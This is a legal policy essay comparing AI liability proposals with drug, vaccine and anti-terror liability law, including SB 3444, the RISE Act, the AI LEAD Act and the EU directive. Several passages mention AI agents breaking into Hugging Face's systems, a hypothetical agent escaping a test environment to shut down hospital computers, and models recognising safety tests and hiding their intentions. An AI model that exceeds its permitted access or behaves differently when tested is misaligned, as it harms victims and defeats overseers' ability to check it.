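A company that wants protection applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for a "designation". The department considers whether the technology works, how large the potential liability is and whether the company would probably deploy it without protection. DHS's *Safety Act Legislation* also requires the company to carry liability insurance for claims arising from a terrorist attack. The department sets the amount, but cannot demand more than private insurers offer on reasonable terms.

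Liability is then capped at the amount of insurance the company is required to carry, and the Act provides no public money for losses above the cap. According to DHS, victims also can sue only in federal court, cannot win punitive damages, and receive less if other sources have already compensated them. A designation typically lasts five years, after which the company must seek renewal.

A company can also apply for certification, which DHS grants only after reviewing the design and concluding that the technology will perform as intended and is safe to use. Certification lets the company use the government contractor defence, which normally protects firms that build equipment to the government's specifications. Under the U.S. Code (2023), courts must presume that the defence applies unless the plaintiff shows that the company committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information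 to DHS.

It is unclear whether these protections would survive a serious challenge. No court had tested them by 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). In 2018 MGM Resorts tried to use the Act against victims of the mass shooting at its Las Vegas property, citing its security contractor's certification, but the parties settled before any court ruled on the issue.

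### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the plainest AI version of this model in Illinois in February 2026. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
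- by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill required the developer to publish a safety protocol describing how it tests for and limits critical harms, and to follow that protocol before releasing the model. At release, the developer also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

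No outsider had to check the documents. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, though the models did not have to pass the agency's tests. The bill's wording required the developer to follow its protocol only until release, although the protocol had to cover monitoring after release.

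The threshold would have had the strange effect of protecting developers only when the harm was large. If a developer carelessly left a gap in its safeguards and an attacker used the model to make a nerve agent, victims could sue the developer for negligence if the attack seriously injured 90 people but not if it injured 110. The bill had no compensation fund or insurance requirement to replace the claims it removed.

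The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how the second type of critical harm might arise, because OpenAI's agents did things that could be crimes if a person did them. Hugging Face could still have sued for losses below $1 billion. If the agents had caused more damage than that, OpenAI could have sought the bill's protection, but it is unclear whether the company would have qualified. The publication rules refer to a model's release, and the models behind these agents were experimental.

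OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. A spokesperson told *Wired* in April that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors also criticized it. Anat Lior said that proving a developer acted intentionally would be very hard and that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

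In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer, who represented OpenAI, told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement.

Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 required developers to publish information only if they wanted immunity, so without the immunity there was almost nothing in it to support. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Cunningham had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

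SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. The law requires large developers to have annual outside audits, and state agencies enforce it. It does not give injured people a right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

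### Protection for tools that professionals use

US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower protection in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Congress has not passed, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use an AI product to serve their clients.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training, performance and limits, and a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known failures and suitable uses, and keep this information up to date. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

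In *Reyes*, Wyeth tried the defence that a drug maker can rely on a professional to weigh the risks. The RISE Act extends this defence to AI developers. If an AI tool misses a tumour that any competent radiologist would have spotted on the scan, the patient can sue the radiologist, who normally has malpractice insurance. The developer's disclosures help the radiologist decide how far to trust the tool.

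This works less well as the tools improve. If an AI tool outperforms most radiologists, relying on it may be reasonable. A patient whose tumour it misses then has no negligence claim against the radiologist, and the developer is immune even if it trained the tool carelessly. Drug law avoids this gap because a warning to the doctor protects the maker only from claims that it failed to warn, not from claims that the drug was badly made.

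### Protection in exchange for private oversight

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to join and earned certification would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models, unless the developer's own conduct was reckless or similarly serious. OpenAI later hired Ball as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

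Ball argues that private bodies could hire technical experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency. But developers might choose the most lenient body. The commission could revoke that body's licence, but it would need enough expertise of its own to notice that the standards were too weak. Transformer reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot in which independent organizations assess AI systems. The pilot may provide some evidence on private assessment.

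### The case for conditional immunity

The best argument for conditional immunity concerns misuse. A frontier model answers questions from millions of strangers, and the developer cannot investigate them all. If one lies about his purpose and uses the answers to poison people, he is the main wrongdoer. Yet the usual tort rule lets victims sue the developer if the misuse was foreseeable, and almost every kind of misuse is foreseeable for a general-purpose tool. A developer could therefore face ruinous claims for crimes it tried to prevent, and it might respond by making its model refuse useful questions about chemistry or computer security.

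A negligence rule already gives a careful developer some protection, but the developer will not know whether it was careful enough until a jury decides years later. Conditional immunity settles that question in advance. Someone has to set the standard of care for frontier models, and Ball's certifiers would at least have technical knowledge that most juries lack.

But the developer is often the only party that can both prevent the misuse and pay for the harm. A poisoner is unlikely to have enough money to compensate 100 victims. The misuse argument also supports only Ball's proposal and part of SB 3444, because there may be no third party to blame when a model commits the equivalent of a crime with no meaningful human intervention.

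Supporters also want uniform rules, since developers sell the same model in every state and could face different duties in each. A federal law such as the RISE Act could provide uniformity, but a state law such as SB 3444 could not, because people injured elsewhere could try to sue under their own state's law. States can also make rules more uniform without granting immunity. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois follow a common template that has effectively become a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those laws align what developers must do to prevent catastrophes, though not how courts decide injury claims.

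The third argument is that immunity for developers that publish their test results would encourage both testing and disclosure. Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it gives useful help with a nerve agent in one of every 200 attempts. If the developer publishes this result and an attack follows, the victims can use it to prove that the danger was foreseeable. A developer that never runs the test doesn't create this evidence, so ordinary liability can discourage developers from testing their models and publishing the results.

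SB 3444 and the RISE Act would only partly achieve this, because both make an exception for recklessness. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, and a frank safety report is excellent evidence of what the developer knew, so a cautious lawyer would still advise vague wording. The SAFETY Act handles this better because a certified company loses its strongest protection if it misleads the reviewer. An AI law could copy that rule and withdraw immunity from any developer that concealed or misstated its test results.

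The public also has less to gain from granting developers immunity in exchange for disclosure now that SB 53 is in effect in California. If lawmakers offered immunity for publishing much the same documents that SB 53 already requires, the public would give up its right to sue and get little new information in return.

### How the proposals compare with the laws they resemble

The PREP Act and the SAFETY Act ask more of companies, or give more to victims, than most of the AI proposals.

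| Question | PREP Act and CICP | SAFETY Act | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the firm do? | Supply a product with FDA permission, under a declaration | Pass a DHS review and buy insurance | Publish a protocol and a report | Publish model documents and inform professionals | Earn certification from a licensed private body |
| Which harms does it cover? | Losses caused by the product | Losses from a terrorist attack | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Errors in professional services | Harm from customers' misuse |
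| Who pays? | Taxpayers, for serious injuries | The firm's insurer | Any attacker; the developer only if reckless or worse | The professional, if negligent | The person who misused the model |
| Must the victim prove fault? | Not for the CICP | Usually | Yes; recklessness or intent | Yes; negligence by the professional, or recklessness by the developer | Usually |
| How does the victim show cause? | With an injury table, or compelling evidence | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court |
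| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | Limits on lost income and death benefits; nobody | The required insurance; nobody | None set | None set | None set |
| Can victims still sue? | Only for wilful misconduct | Yes, in federal court; certification adds a strong defence | Yes, but the developer only for recklessness or intent | Yes, the professional | Yes, the misuser |

Both federal laws require the government to decide that a particular product deserves protection. The health secretary decides for a specific disease and period, and DHS decides for one technology at a time. SB 3444 would have protected every frontier model whose developer published the required documents, whether the model was used to design vaccines or write advertisements. The PREP Act's emergency requirement is loose, as the extension to 2029 shows, but a declaration still identifies a public need and has an expiry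 date.

The schemes also differ in how much review they require. PREP products have to satisfy the FDA, and SAFETY Act products have to satisfy DHS. Ball's proposed certification is comparable, though a private body would carry it out. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act requires anyone to approve an AI model. Lawmakers could start improving SB 3444 by requiring independent audits, which Illinois has since adopted without offering immunity in return.

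The largest gap in the three AI proposals is that none includes a compensation fund or an insurance requirement, although under the RISE Act injured people can often still sue an insured professional. The CICP is slow to accept claims and pays limited amounts, but in creating it Congress recognized that people who lose the right to sue need another way to get compensation. The SAFETY Act requires companies to buy insurance. Haykel's combination of outside audits, immunity and a compensation fund is closer to the federal laws than any of the three.

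Victims would have found it easier to sue under SB 3444 than under the PREP Act, because they would have had to prove recklessness rather than wilful misconduct and would not have needed the government to act first. This would have done little for victims of a developer that was merely careless. Under a PREP-style law, the 110 people injured by the nerve agent could at least apply to a fund. Under a SAFETY-style law, they could claim against the developer's insurance, up to its limit, if the developer had a designation but no certification. Under SB 3444, they would have had a claim only against the attacker.

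The SAFETY Act is the better precedent for misuse because it also deals with harm that begins with a criminal's act. A similar AI law could require an expert review of each frontier model and a set amount of insurance, and cap the developer's liability at that amount. The review would be harder than DHS's review of a baggage scanner, which can be tested against the bombs it is supposed to find, because a frontier model has no such limited purpose. A five-year approval would also make little sense, since the developer may replace the model within months.

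## The prescription drug model: government approval and ordinary lawsuits together

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug in the United States has to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective, and patients injured by the drug can usually still sue. Supporters of the prescription drug model want the same for AI developers, so that injured people could sue a developer even if a regulator had approved its product. They argue that approval and lawsuits catch different mistakes. An agency examines a product before it is sold, mostly using the company's data. A lawsuit begins after an actual injury and can force the company to hand over documents the agency never saw.

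No US agency has to approve a frontier model, so for now most of these supporters are trying to ensure that injured people can sue. The Trump administration partly agrees with them, since it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). How strong that guarantee is depends on what an injured person has to prove, which American courts have spent about sixty years working out for drugs.

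### What patients can sue a drug maker for

The simplest claim is for a manufacturing defect. If a factory error puts ten times the intended dose into a batch of tablets, the maker is liable to anyone the tablets poison, however careful its quality control was.

In a design claim, the plaintiff attacks the drug's formula. These claims are much harder to win because many useful drugs cannot be made harmless. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. In 1965 it addressed this problem in a passage known as comment k, which covers "unavoidably unsafe" products that nobody yet knows how to make safe but that do enough good to justify selling them. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injuries but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. The maker of such a product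 is not strictly liable for its side effects if it prepares the product properly and gives proper warnings. Congress used the word "unavoidable" in the 1986 vaccine law, and the justices in *Bruesewitz* disagreed about whether it had also adopted comment k's meaning.

States differ on which drugs comment k protects. In 1991, Utah's Supreme Court extended it to every FDA-approved prescription drug. Most states decide drug by drug, and a court may ask whether a safer design was available.

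An AI developer could make a similar argument, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose model that never gives harmful advice. The argument would be strongest for errors that every current model makes. It would be weak if the developer had left out a safeguard that its competitors used, since that danger was avoidable.

Patients therefore sue mostly over warnings. A maker has to warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. Under the learned intermediary rule, which nearly every state follows, it warns the doctor rather than the patient. Suppose a blood pressure drug can damage the kidneys. If the maker warns doctors of this and a doctor prescribes the drug without asking about kidney disease, the doctor may be liable for malpractice, but the maker is not. If the maker left out the kidney risk, the patient can sue the maker, but usually has to show that the doctor would have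 acted differently with the full information.

Some courts don't apply the rule where the doctor's role is missing or weaker. The court in *Reyes* made an exception for a vaccine given at a clinic, and New Jersey's Supreme Court made one in 1999 for drugs that makers advertise directly to consumers.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Drug makers have often argued that FDA approval should settle whether a warning or design was good enough. The US Supreme Court accepted versions of that argument in three well-known cases and rejected it in a fourth, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

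Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's brand-name drug for nausea, by a quick method called IV push. The drug entered an artery, she developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use a slower, safer drip. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for a label that the FDA had approved, but it lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. FDA rules let a brand-name maker strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both state and federal law. The Court said the result would be different if there were clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

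In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often permanent movement disorder, and argued that the label had understated the risk. The Court ruled against them 5–4. Federal law required generic makers to copy the brand-name label, so the makers could not have strengthened the warning as state law required. The majority acknowledged that the women could have sued if their pharmacists had dispensed the brand-name version.

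*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) applied this reasoning to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and had a rare reaction that destroyed more than half of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her $21 million. The Court overturned the award, again by five to four, because federal law barred Mutual from changing the label or the formula, which had to match the brand-name drug's. The appeals court had suggested that Mutual could have stopped selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a company could escape almost any conflict between state and federal law by leaving the market.

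Medical devices have their own statute, which expressly bars states from adding to federal safety requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter beyond the maximum pressure on its label. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued over the catheter's design and labelling, among other things, and lost in the Supreme Court by eight votes to one. The Court held that a duty under state tort law counts as a requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own rules.

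The depth of the FDA's review mattered in *Riegel*. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over part of a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled a device already on the market. Reviews of that kind took an average of 20 hours.

Congress expressly blocked many suits over high-risk devices but wrote no such clause for prescription drugs. The outcome of a drug suit therefore depends on whether the maker could have made the change that state law demanded without first getting federal permission, as Wyeth could and the generic makers could not.

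On that test, AI developers are in Wyeth's position, because they can retrain a model, add a filter or publish a warning without asking any federal agency. Their position would change if Congress expressly barred state claims, or if it required federal permission to change a model after release.

### What the Halcion lawsuit uncovered

In 1988, Ilo Grundberg of Utah shot and killed her mother while taking Halcion, a sleeping pill the FDA had approved in 1982. Prosecutors dropped the case after psychiatrists concluded that the drug had affected her mind. She sued the maker, Upjohn, over the drug's design and warnings. In her lawsuit, Utah's Supreme Court extended comment k to all approved drugs, so she lost the strict liability claim over design. But the court made an exception for companies that had given the FDA inaccurate or incomplete information.

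As the trial approached in 1991, Upjohn acknowledged errors in its report of an early study on prison inmates. The report had left out many of the inmates' side effects, including psychiatric ones. Upjohn said the omissions were mistakes in transcribing data. It settled with Grundberg that August, and Britain suspended sales of the drug in October.

The FDA kept Halcion on the market with stronger warnings, and a 1997 review by the US Institute of Medicine found it safe and effective at the recommended dose. The lawsuit had exposed missing data that the approval process had not caught, but regulators and scientists had to judge how much the data mattered. A lawsuit could expose an AI developer's internal test results in the same way, if the developer had kept them.

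### Bills that would make AI a product

The AI LEAD Act would extend product liability to AI systems nationwide. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker.

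The AI LEAD Act adapts the claims people bring against drug makers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, people could sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect present at deployment. They could prove a design claim by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill would also create a federal right to sue, so the outcome would depend less on whether a state's courts regard software as a product. The Center for Humane Technology supported the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, citing parents who had told the Senate about children who died after being manipulated by chatbots. Congress has not passed the bill.

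Courts may reach a similar result without a statute. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead in 2025. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the ruling as a sign that courts are starting to regard AI systems as products. The ruling is limited evidence because the parties settled and no appeals court decided the point.

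The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026). It will have legal force only in states that enact it. The bill covers only frontier models and declares them products even when the developer supplies them as an online service. Under the bill, as with prescription drugs, complying with a regulation or industry standard "does not by itself defeat liability".

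The bill would keep each state's existing tests for a defect but direct courts to consider whether people could realistically monitor the model and stop it in time, whether the developer had reasonable safeguards against misuse, and whether testers had enough independence, time and access before release. The developer would have to keep its test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If the developer could not produce these records, a court could infer that they would have hurt its case. That rule would make a discovery like the one in the Halcion case more likely.

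It would also stop developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers. The woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin on the advice of a health assistant could sue both the frontier developer and the small company that built the assistant. The developer could avoid liability only by proving that someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, and that the alteration had caused her injury. Ordinary instructions and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count. She would still have to prove that the model was defective, and one wrong answer might not be enough. Her case would be much stronger if she could show that the model often missed dangerous drug combinations and that the developer's tests had shown this.

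The bill makes any business that deploys a defective model jointly and severally liable if its own conduct contributed to the harm. The woman could therefore collect all her damages from the small company, which would then have to recover the developer's share, though she would probably pursue the richer developer first. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a leaflet promoting the bill, is wrong to say that liability falls only on frontier developers and not on startups.

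### Bills about AI agents that break into computers

Two proposals from autumn 2026 respond to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant meant to gain unauthorized access, and no person at OpenAI told its agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who once led cybersecurity work in the Justice Department's computer crime unit, as saying he would not look to the current law for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagrees with part of this defence, arguing that only the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they were capable of it.

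Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Targeted News Service lists it as a discussion draft, an early version that a lawmaker publishes for comment. Stanciuc reports that the bill would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face fits that description.

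Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would add criminal as well as civil penalties for hacking by AI agents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Reports differ on what conduct would create liability under the bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes liability for developers who design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly. Stanciuc describes liability for developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence.

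The choice of liability standard could decide a case. Suppose a developer tests an agent in an isolated environment that meets the best current standards, but the agent finds an unknown flaw, escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. The developer would have to pay under the CLAIM Act, but probably not under a negligence standard. If the developer had instead skipped a routine security check without realizing how dangerous that was, it would be negligent but might not be reckless. A civil recklessness standard would therefore add little for victims who can already sue for negligence, except by covering losses that negligence law does not.

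It is also unclear whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but Roll Call and LaCasse wrote that week that the senators planned to introduce it. Congress has passed neither this bill nor the CLAIM Act.

### The Senate draft and the fate of state lawsuits

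Another Senate proposal would add some of the government control that the liability bills lack. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps.

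A power to block sales is weaker than the FDA's approval requirement, which keeps a drug off the market until the agency agrees to its sale. With only a power to block, a model would go on sale unless officials found a problem in time, so an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

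For injured people, the most important part of the draft may be its plan to override state AI laws. The reports do not establish whether the plan would cover ordinary injury claims, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If Congress barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on frontier models, developers would cite *Riegel* to argue that the word also covers state negligence and product liability claims. If they won, they could have the protection that a device maker gets after 1,200 hours of review, even though their own review was closer to the 20-hour kind. Congress could prevent most of that argument by adding a sentence that preserves state injury claims.

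Other drafts raise the same problem. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would also preempt state AI frameworks, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act have an advantage because Congress can keep a federal right to sue even if it overrides state law.

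### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further than any of these bills. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Because developers replace their models often, it should soon cover most frontier models Europeans use.

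A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

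If the woman on warfarin lived in Lyon, she could claim against the small company as the assistant's manufacturer and against the frontier developer as the maker of a defective component. She would not need to know how the model worked inside. The presumptions would help her less in showing that she took the ibuprofen because of the advice, since that depends on her own conduct and not on the technology. She had the same difficulty under a vaccine-style fund.

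Meeting safety regulations is not a general defence. A company is not liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, and similar reasoning protects American makers of generic drugs. It can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit that defence. AI developers are likely to rely on it often because they cannot fully predict how a new model will behave.

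Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it to recover its business losses.

| Question | US prescription drug law | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Injuries from defective drugs | Harm from defective AI systems | Harm from defective frontier models | Individuals' injuries, and damage to their private property and data |
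| Who pays? | The maker; the doctor for malpractice | The developer; sometimes the deployer | The developer, distributors and deployers | The manufacturer and makers of defective components, among others |
| Must the victim prove fault? | Usually, in practice | Depends on the claim | Depends on the state and the claim | No, but must prove a defect |
| How does the victim show cause? | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court | With evidence; missing records count against the developer | With evidence, helped by presumptions |
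| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | No general ceiling; some states limit parts of an award | None reported | None | None |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes, unless federal law preempts the claim | Yes, under a new federal right | Yes, under state law | Yes |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Introduced, not passed | Proposed to states | Applies from December 9 |

### Does a business that deploys AI resemble a prescribing doctor?

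Developers seldom deal directly with everyone their models affect. A bank, hospital or airline may buy access to a model and build its own service on it, and it is legally unsettled how the developer and this deployer should share responsibility. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that both shape the model's behaviour. If deployers are like prescribing doctors, a developer could meet its duty to warn by telling them about the model's risks.

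The comparison works for professionals such as radiologists, the kind of user the RISE Act relies on. But as with drugs, warning them would give the developer a defense only against claims that it failed to warn.

Unlike a doctor prescribing a drug, an airline with a customer service chatbot does not assess each customer before the chatbot answers, and it may know little about how the model behaves. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers have almost exclusive access to the training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is safe, while businesses further down the chain have limited ability to test it. Its bill would therefore require warnings good enough to protect end users as well as deployers. When a person uses a developer's own chatbot, there is no intermediary, so the case is much like *Reyes*.

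The AI LEAD Act treats most deployers more like retailers. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorization. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Many states protect retailers similarly when a manufacturer can pay. The retailer comparison fits the airline better than the doctor comparison does, and the solvency condition protects customers if the developer goes bankrupt.

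A deployer should bear more responsibility as it makes more of the important choices. If an airline lets its chatbot cancel bookings and ignores the developer's advice to require human confirmation, a passenger stranded by a mistaken cancellation has a good claim against the airline. The developer may still share the blame if it knew that businesses routinely ignored that advice.

### Suing without anything like a drug trial

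The most obvious objection to this model is that AI has no equivalent of the FDA. Before approval, a drug maker normally tests a drug on increasingly large groups of people, often comparing it with a placebo, and the agency reviews the results. Frontier developers choose most of their own tests. Roll Call reports that several signed a White House commitment in September 2026 that included testing, and that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked the Senate to require independent testing.

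Drug trials also help courts, because when a patient sues, both sides can usually cite studies that estimate how often the drug causes the injury. A person harmed by an AI model may have no comparable figures, which would leave a jury little evidence for deciding whether an alternative design was safer. Justice Scalia argued in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, so it may condemn a design that does more good than harm. A jury could make the same mistake about a medical AI model that has given thousands of people sound advice.

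Supporters of lawsuits can reply that this objection strengthens their case. The Court in *Riegel* protected a decision an expert agency had made after weighing a device's risks and benefits. No agency has done this for a frontier model, so a court hearing a lawsuit would be second-guessing only the developer. *Lohr* supports this reply, because the Court allowed a suit where the FDA's review had been shallow.

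Even a good drug trial can miss rare injuries. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including any such injury. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will be seriously harmed. AI developers can run automated tests far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit patients, which should help them find rare failures. But LaCasse reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing company Apollo Research, told senators that models are getting better at recognizing safety tests and may hide their true intentions. A drug works the same way in a trial as it does after approval. If an AI model behaves differently when it is being tested, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety, and there is more need for a legal remedy when the result turns out to be wrong.

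The reply is a convincing reason to keep the courts open, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Rules on keeping and disclosing test results would do more to supply it, and American bills could borrow them from the Future of Life Institute's proposal or the EU directive. Lawsuits also come too late to keep a dangerous product off the market. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, many because they prove unsafe or ineffective, so American courts deal only with injuries from the few that do. Without mandatory testing, courts would have to deal with harm from any AI model that a developer decided to release.

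## Drug and vaccine injury schemes that keep the right to sue

A lawsuit over a drug can take years, and a patient who loses gets nothing. The 1986 vaccine law and the PREP Act give injured Americans another source of money, but the first also protects manufacturers from some lawsuits and the second from nearly all. Supporters of keeping the right to sue think compensation can be offered without limiting lawsuits. They want a fund or an insurer to pay injured people promptly, without proof of fault, and leave them free to sue. Germany, Sweden, Japan and Britain each adopted some version of this between 1976 and 1979, and none of them gave drug makers immunity in return.

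### Germany after thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it injured about 5,000 children in West Germany before the company withdrew it in 1961. Many of the children had missing or shortened limbs. A criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers ended in 1970 without a verdict. The company agreed to pay 100 million marks, and parliament put the money into a foundation for the children but extinguished their claims against the company.

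For future drugs, parliament instead passed the Medicines Act of 1976, which makes the company that markets an authorised drug strictly liable if the drug kills someone or substantially damages their health. According to *Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*, an English text of the relevant chapter, the patient must also show either that the drug's harmful effects exceed what is tolerable under current medical knowledge, or that its labelling or instructions did not reflect that knowledge. For example, hair loss in most patients is tolerable for a cancer drug but would not be for a headache pill.

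This condition defeats some claims. According to *Impfschaden-Urteil*, a court in Mainz rejected a woman's suit against AstraZeneca over its COVID-19 vaccine because vaccination had such a great benefit to the public. A patient severely injured by a drug can therefore lose because the drug does more good than harm overall. The VICP, by contrast, was built for people injured by vaccines that are worth using.

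The Act helps patients more on causation. If a drug could have caused the injury in the patient's particular circumstances, the court presumes that it did. If a woman's liver fails three weeks after she starts an antibiotic that can damage the liver, for example, the court looks at her dose, the timing, her symptoms and her earlier health, and she doesn't have to rule out every other explanation. The presumption does not apply if something else, such as hepatitis, could also have caused the failure. The company generally cannot defeat the presumption by blaming another drug she was taking, which stops two makers from each blaming the other.

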